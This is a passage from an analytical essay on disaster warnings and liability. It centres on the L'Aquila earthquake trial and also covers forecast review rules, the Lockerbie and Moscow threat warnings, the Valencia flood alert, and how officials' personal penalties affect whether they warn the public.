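Reviewers can also suppress a correct minority view. Supporters of Giampaolo Giuliani believe this happened before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. In a 1989 book, Richard Olson and colleagues argued that scientists treated Brady with the hostility that the historian Thomas Kuhn said new ideas often meet. Some scientists were certainly hostile, and one asked how the panel could be sure that the prediction didn't come from *The Tibetan Book of the Dead*.

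Hough, who drew on the transcript and the recollections of several participants, agrees with the panel's conclusions. Brady hadn't sent the council his latest theories beforehand, and he couldn't explain how they led to his dates. Even someone with unconventional views could see that his warning periods contradicted his own equation. NEPEC has also listened to outsiders. According to the USGS, in 1988 it invited the Soviet scientist Vladimir Keilis-Borok to a review of his group's methods, which had led to a prediction of a major earthquake in California or western Nevada by the end of 1991.

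A mistaken review is also much less dangerous than a ban, because the public can't discover the reviewers' mistakes if forecasters are silenced. NEPEC couldn't stop Brady from speaking, and he stood by his prediction for months after the council rejected it.

A fair rule would therefore leave forecasters free to publish, but ask four things of them first:

1. State the place, period, size and probability, the base rate, and what would count as a failure.
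2. Record the forecast before the period begins, and don't move the dates. Brady promised to withdraw if the expected precursors didn't appear, but Sol and Turan say that he repeatedly explained their absence away instead.
3. Give independent experts the full method and a list of all earlier forecasts, including the failures. The experts should have a deadline. Two weeks was enough for Browning's prediction, and if the danger is closer than that, the forecaster should go to the authorities at once.
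4. Publish the experts' opinion alongside the forecast, even if it is unfavourable.

Some people will ignore any such rule and publish their predictions, and officials will still have to answer the public's questions about them. Spence and colleagues recommend that preparedness advice issued while a prediction is causing concern always include an expert evaluation of it. In 1990 most agencies around New Madrid sent out preparedness leaflets without one, and many readers took them as a sign that Browning might be right.

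## Withheld warnings, false reassurance and legal liability

American seismologists were slow to respond to Iben Browning's earthquake prediction in 1990. In March 2009, Italian officials responded quickly to an amateur's earthquake predictions, but one of them told the public there was no danger. Six days later, an earthquake killed 309 people in and around L'Aquila, and a court later convicted seven men of manslaughter.

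### L'Aquila, from the first tremors to the earthquake

In October 2008, small earthquakes began to shake L'Aquila, a medieval city in the mountains east of Rome. The local prosecutor counted 69 of them in January 2009, 78 in February and 100 in March, according to *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011). Earthquakes had largely destroyed the city in 1461 and 1703. Many families still followed an old custom of leaving the house after a strong tremor and spending the night in a square or a car.

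Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, measured radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock, with four detectors he had built himself. At least two of his earthquake predictions, on 17 February and 30 March, were false alarms. Jordan and colleagues found no evidence that he gave the authorities a valid prediction of the earthquake that later came. Giuliani says that on 30 March civil-protection officials cited him for causing public alarm and forbade him to make any more public statements. That afternoon a magnitude-4.1 earthquake shook the city.

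Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, called the government's Major Risks Commission to meet in L'Aquila the next day. In a phone call that investigators had tapped, he told a local official that the meeting would be "more of a media operation" to reassure the public (Jordan, 2013, *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting*).

The experts met for about an hour on 31 March. Enzo Boschi, the president of the national geophysics institute, said an earthquake like the one in 1703 was unlikely in the short term but nobody could rule it out. The commission concluded that a series of small earthquakes was not a sure sign that a large one would follow. Prosecutors later said the commission had hardly discussed the city's weak buildings or what residents should do. A local councillor thanked the experts for enabling her to "reassure" the public, according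 to Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake*.

Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head and a hydraulic engineer, went much further in a television interview recorded before the meeting and broadcast after it. He said the scientific community had told him there was no danger, because the tremors were discharging energy. When the journalist suggested that everyone should have a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a local red.

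The argument about energy is wrong. About 2,800 earthquakes of magnitude 4 release as much energy as one of magnitude 6.3, so the tremors had relieved very little of the stress. They had also temporarily raised the chance of a large earthquake.

Shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April a magnitude-3.9 earthquake shook the city. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, discussed with his wife and their frightened nine-year-old daughter whether to spend the night outside. He remembered the official reassurances and persuaded them to stay inside. At 3:32 a.m. the magnitude-6.3 earthquake brought down their apartment building, killing his wife, his daughter and five other people.

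### What the court punished

The prosecutor in the L'Aquila earthquake trial, Fabio Picuti, charged seven men with carrying out a "superficial analysis" of the risk and giving the public false reassurances, as quoted in Discover's *The Verdict of the l'Aquila Earthquake Trial Sends the Wrong Message*. He told Hall that he knew nobody could predict earthquakes. In the popular account, however, Italy tried scientists for failing to predict one, and more than 5,000 scientists signed an open letter making this complaint. In October 2012 the judge, Marco Billi, convicted all seven men and sentenced them to six years in prison, two more than the prosecution had requested.

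Scotti's *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* summarises Judge Billi's reasons, which run to almost 1,000 pages. Billi accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, but held that the law required the commission to assess the risk, which depends on buildings and people as well as on faults. He also reasoned that if nobody can predict an earthquake, nobody can predict that one won't happen.

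A manslaughter conviction also required a link between the reassurance and particular deaths. The judge considered the victims one by one and asked their relatives three things:

1. What had the victim done after earlier tremors?
2. Had the victim heard the conclusions of the 31 March meeting?
3. Did the victim behave differently afterwards?

He found the defendants not liable for the deaths of people who had stayed at home for other reasons or would have died anyway. One was an elderly woman who usually slept near the door after tremors, but her roof collapsed too suddenly for her to get out.

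In November 2014, three appeal judges acquitted the six scientists and engineers. They upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for 13 of the 29 deaths in the case but cut his sentence to two years (Scientific American, *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*) and suspended it (Mackinnon, 2014). Italy's highest court confirmed the six acquittals on 20 November 2015 (INGV, *Verdict of the Supreme Court*) and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, 2015).

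### The cases for and against conviction

The prosecution had a strong case about the reassurance itself. Many residents already had a cheap way to protect themselves, and some gave it up because an official said there was no danger. Suppose there was a 1% chance of a large earthquake in the next few days, and that it would kill 5% of the people sleeping in a weak building. At the $3 million per life used earlier for Japan, avoiding that risk was worth $1,500 a person, much more than a few nights in a car would cost. At a 0.1% chance it was worth $150, which might still be enough. The probabilities are invented, but they show how it could have been wrong to tell someone in an old stone house that there was "no danger", even if a general evacuation would also have been a mistake.

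The defence had the better case about the scientists. A 1988 study of three other parts of Italy had found that about 2% of medium-sized earthquakes in swarms were followed by a major one within several days, so "unlikely, but not excluded" was a fair summary. De Bernardinis spoke before the meeting, so he can't have been reporting its conclusions, and its minutes don't mention any discharge of energy. Two of the scientists told prosecutors they strongly disagreed with the idea. The defence also argued that nobody had proved a clear causal link between the meeting and what residents did.

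Officials could also get into trouble for being too cautious. In 1985 Giuseppe Zamberletti, then head of civil protection, ordered people out of several villages in Tuscany after an earthquake swarm. No major earthquake followed, and he faced an investigation for causing public panic.

However, Hoke, a lawyer for the American Society of Civil Engineers, points out that none of the commission's members publicly corrected De Bernardinis before the earthquake. Boschi said he hadn't known about the press conference until he was back in Rome, but Franco Barberi, the commission's acting president, took part in it. When an official misreports an expert's advice on television, the expert has at least a professional duty to say so.

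Physics World's *L’Aquila verdict quashed* reports that the seismologist Lucy Jones thought the appeal court had reached an appropriate result, but said that scientists must take responsibility for how their information reaches the public. John Mutter, a seismologist at Columbia University who refused to sign the open letter, told Hall that the defendants deserved a fine or censure rather than jail. That seems a better response to the scientists' silence than a manslaughter conviction or no penalty.

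### What the international commission recommended

Thomas Jordan, who chaired the international commission, thinks Giuliani's predictions distracted the authorities and drew them into answering the yes-or-no question of whether a larger earthquake would come. They didn't know, but they wanted to calm people, and many residents heard their answer as an "anti-alarm", a definite statement that no large earthquake would happen. It would have been more useful to say that the chance had risen, perhaps as much as 100-fold, but was probably still below 1%, and that people in weak buildings should take precautions.

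The commission's main remedy was to separate scientific advice from public decisions. Scientists would estimate the probability of an earthquake, and civil authorities would weigh the cost of each precaution against the harm it might prevent. Jordan and colleagues made several recommendations to support this:

- Publish earthquake probabilities continuously, including in quiet periods, so that people know what a normal figure looks like before a crisis begins.
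- Set up an independent panel of experts that meets regularly, reports directly to the head of civil protection and also evaluates amateur predictions.
- Decide in advance which precautions to take at which probabilities, and publish the rules.

Italy has since built a forecasting system but has only partly followed the advice on openness, because the forecasts go mainly to officials.

If scientists only estimate the risk, officials must still tell residents what to do. Mutter said that people know nobody can predict earthquakes and "just want clear advice". Officials would have to turn a 1% chance into different advice for people in stone houses and people in modern ones. Separating the roles would work best if scientists published their own estimate and officials published their decision with the reasons for it, so that anyone could see whether an official had misreported the science.

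Seeber and Menke (2012), in *An Alternative to Viewing Seismologists as Criminals*, also think the seismologists' main mistake was to answer yes or no. They add that the response should depend on how much the probability has risen rather than on how high it is. That is wrong under the cost–loss rule, because a 100-fold rise from one in a million gives only one in 10,000, too low to justify leaving home.

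### A warning for embassy staff

Officials at L'Aquila gave everyone the same misleading message, but in December 1988 American officials had warned only some people of a bomb threat. On 5 December an anonymous caller told the US embassy in Helsinki that a bomb would destroy a Pan Am flight from Frankfurt to the United States within two weeks. The US aviation regulator passed the threat to airlines, and the embassy in Moscow posted it for its staff, but no one told ordinary passengers. On 21 December a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 270 people. The flight had left from London, but the bomb and some of the passengers had come on a connecting flight from Frankfurt.

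Investigators concluded that the call was a hoax and that its resemblance to the bombing was a coincidence. The bomb exploded two days after the end of the two-week period the caller had given. The families complained that if the threat was credible enough for diplomats to consider when they booked flights home for Christmas, other passengers should have had the same chance. That complaint applied even if the caller knew nothing about the bombing.

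In 1990 Congress prohibited officials from notifying only selected passengers of a threat to aviation, unless the threat applies only to them. The State Department also adopted a "no double standard" policy. When it shares important security information with official Americans abroad, it must generally share it with other Americans who face the same threat. The policy can tempt officials to warn nobody, because they generally can't warn their own staff without warning the public too.

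### The Moscow warning of March 2024

On 7 March 2024 the US embassy in Moscow publicly warned that extremists had imminent plans to attack large gatherings in the city, including concerts. It advised Americans to avoid such gatherings for the next 48 hours. The United States also warned the Russian government privately. A 2015 directive requires American intelligence agencies to warn the intended victims of a planned killing, whatever their nationality, with some exceptions.

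On 19 March President Vladimir Putin dismissed the public warnings as blackmail intended to frighten Russians and destabilise their society. Three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue on the edge of Moscow, and Islamic State claimed responsibility. *The Washington Post* reported that American officials had privately named the hall as a possible target. The head of Russia's security service said the information had been too general, although his agency had acted on it.

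By the strict definition, the embassy's public warning was a false alarm, because the attack came 13 days after the 48-hour warning period ended. The warning was still right about the kind of target, the city and roughly the time. The attackers may have postponed their plan because of extra security after the warning, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

The warning probably did little for most Russians who might have gone to a concert, because it was meant for Americans and their own government told Russians not to trust it. A government warned by a hostile country has some reason to suspect manipulation, but it can tighten security at concert halls without trusting the sender's motives.

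### Valencia: a warning that came too late

Spain's weather agency issued a red warning, its highest, for part of Valencia province soon after 7:30 a.m. on 29 October 2024. The University of Valencia had already cancelled that day's classes. The regional government's emergency committee met at 5 p.m., but the alert to mobile phones didn't go out until 8:11 p.m., after floodwater had been pouring through towns south of the city of Valencia for more than an hour. About 230 people died in the province.

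The alert told people to avoid travelling. It didn't tell them to go upstairs or to stay out of underground garages, where people died trying to save their cars. Regional officials blamed the river authority for not telling them how fast one of the ravines was rising. That may explain part of the delay, but the committee didn't need an exact flow to send a general warning that afternoon.

A judge in the town of Catarroja opened a criminal inquiry into possible negligent homicide. The formal suspects include Salomé Pradas, then the regional minister in charge of emergencies, and her deputy, Emilio Argüeso. Both deny responsibility. Carlos Mazón, the regional president, had spent much of that afternoon at lunch with a journalist, and he announced his resignation in November 2025. At the end of 2025 the investigation was still under way and nobody had stood trial.

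### Why organisations conceal danger

In *Man-made Catastrophes and Risk Information Concealment* (2016), Dmitry Chernov and Didier Sornette examined some 25 disasters in which people inside an organisation knew of a danger but didn't pass the information on. Several of their cases show how this happens without anyone wanting a disaster:

- *Money and deadlines.* The company that built the Vajont dam in northern Italy knew that the mountainside above its reservoir was moving, but kept testing the reservoir at high levels. In October 1963 the slope fell into the water, and the resulting wave killed about 2,000 people. Prosecutors had earlier tried a journalist, Tina Merlin, for spreading alarm about the danger. She was acquitted.
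- *Secrecy.* Soviet specialists had discovered by 1983 that pushing in the control rods of a Chernobyl-type reactor could briefly raise its power. The operators at Chernobyl didn't know this when they pressed the emergency shutdown button in April 1986.
- *Bad news that stops on the way up.* On the night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers warned that cold could stop the rubber seals in its booster rockets from working. Their managers overruled them, and the NASA officials who gave final approval didn't hear about the dispute.

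The incentives are similar in each case. Admitting a danger causes problems immediately, while the disaster may never come. If a dam has a 1% chance of failing each year, a manager who stays for five years has a 95% chance of leaving before it fails. Someone who reports the danger may lose a promotion, and if the resulting repair prevents a disaster, nobody will know.

Chernov and Sornette chose disasters and then looked for concealment, so organisations that hid a danger and avoided disaster are mostly missing from their cases. The cases help explain how concealment happens, but they can't show how much it raises the risk. L'Aquila also differs from Vajont because the hazard wasn't secret: Italy's official hazard map had been public for years. Officials there chose a comforting message before the experts had met.

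### Panic, uncertainty and secret sources

Officials who withhold a warning often say they want to avoid panic. Sociologists have studied panic since the 1950s and have generally found that frantic flight without regard for others is rare in disasters. Enrico Quarantelli, one of the first to study it, concluded that it tends to happen when people believe they are trapped and the last way out is closing. John Drury, Chris Cocking and Steve Reicher collected accounts from survivors of the London bombings of July 2005 for a study published in 2009. They found many descriptions of strangers helping one another and few of selfish behaviour.

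Survivors may prefer to remember the kindness, and people caught in an explosion are in a different position from people who hear a warning days ahead. But responses to warnings also suggest that people don't usually panic. During Japan's advisory in August 2024, people bought water and cancelled hotel bookings, which cost some businesses money, but they did not panic. Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued in 2008 that officials' fear of panic can do more harm than public panic, because it leads them to withhold information that people need.

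Withholding a warning about a named bank can be justified, because publishing it can start a run that destroys the bank. This reason doesn't apply to warnings about floods or earthquakes.

Uncertainty is a better reason to withhold some warnings. Suppose an aviation regulator receives 500 threats a year and only one per decade is genuine. Each threat has a one in 5,000 chance of being real, and if the regulator published them all, passengers would see more than one a day and learn almost nothing. The American law of 1990 therefore requires officials to consider how specific and credible a threat is, whether they can counter it themselves, and whether passengers could protect themselves. Uncertainty justifies withholding weak threats but not telling people they are safe, because officials who are unsure whether a threat is real can't rule it out.

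Protecting sources can be a good reason to keep terrorism warnings secret. If a warning reveals that an informer has talked, the informer may be killed and the police may miss the next attack. But officials can often publish a warning without revealing how they got the information. The Moscow alert named a kind of target and a period without identifying a source. If even that would reveal too much, officials may be able to cancel the event or search the building on some other pretext. This reason for secrecy doesn't apply to natural disasters, because revealing how a fault is monitored doesn't make it harder to monitor.

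### Does liability improve warnings or silence experts?

Etienne and Palermo (2012), in *The L’Aquila earthquake case is not “science on trial”*, argue that Italian officials had often played down dangers because they paid little for being wrong. Liability raises that price, but it can easily raise it too far. Suppose an official expects a personal penalty M for a miss and F for a false alarm. If the probability of disaster is p, silence has an expected penalty of pM and a warning has one of (1 − p)F. The official does better by warning if

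p > F ÷ (F + M)

If the penalties for a missed disaster and a false alarm are equal, the official will warn only when the disaster is more likely than not. If the penalty for a miss is 20 times as large, the threshold falls to about 5%, which is still too high to have prompted a warning at L'Aquila. If it is 1,000 times as large, the official will warn at 0.1%, and people will hear warnings constantly. There is no reason to expect an official's personal penalties to produce the threshold that the cost–loss rule would set for the public.

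The L'Aquila prosecution frightened experts. Boschi told Hall that he used to answer journalists' questions but scientists now had to "shut up". Warner Marzocchi, a seismologist at Boschi's institute and a member of the international commission, told Lucibella, a reporter for the American Physical Society's newspaper, that he was scared to say anything. He also asked how a court could call someone negligent when almost no country had an accepted procedure for communicating earthquake forecasts. A geologist later told Scienza in rete that many seismologists had changed how they communicate, partly out of fear and partly because nobody was sure who was responsible for what.

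Other officials became more cautious. In January 2013, three months after the convictions, thousands of people in the Garfagnana, in the mountains of Tuscany, spent a night outdoors after the authorities passed on a warning that more earthquakes were possible. No damaging earthquake came that night. This is only one case, and a previous earthquake there had already made people nervous, but a heavy penalty for missed earthquakes would produce this kind of caution.

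The prosecution may also have done some good. During the trial, Parliament rewrote the vague definition of "prediction" in the civil-protection law, and Scotti thinks the clearer wording would probably not have supported a manslaughter conviction. The commission was also reorganised. Nemec (2013), in *Geoethical suggestions for reducing risk of next (not only strong) earthquakes*, argues that a scientist who accepts a state post must also accept a high degree of personal responsibility. That is reasonable if the scientist knows beforehand what the post requires.

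The standard that courts apply matters at least as much as the penalty. In 2010 Italy's highest court, ruling on the 1998 landslides that devastated the town of Sarno, held that a competent official should assume the most destructive possible outcome. An official who followed that rule would have to evacuate a city during every earthquake swarm. The court retreated from that rule in its L'Aquila judgment. In the round table *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017), the legal scholar Domenico Notaro approves of the retreat, but doubts that criminal law can deal well with failures spread across a whole organisation, where it is hard to attribute the outcome to any one person.

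Proving causation is another obstacle. In April 2024 German prosecutors dropped their investigation of the official who had led the Ahr district during the 2021 flood. They criticised how the district had managed the disaster but couldn't establish that different decisions would have saved particular lives. Courts will therefore tend to punish officials who reassured people more often than officials who said nothing, because relatives can testify to what they heard.

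If officials are punished only when someone dies, their punishment depends heavily on luck. If the chance of a large earthquake at L'Aquila was 1%, then 99 times out of 100 De Bernardinis's remark about wine would have had no consequences for him or anyone else. Prosecuting only when the earthquake happens repeats the mistake of judging forecasters only after disasters. It also deters poorly, because an official who gives a false reassurance will almost always get away with it.

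A better system would review what officials say in every crisis, whether or not a disaster follows. An independent panel could correct false statements within a day, and officials who knowingly misreport scientific advice could face fines or dismissal. Only deliberate concealment or reckless disregard for life would lead to criminal charges. At L'Aquila, a correction on 1 April would have given the Vittorini family five days to hear it before the earthquake.
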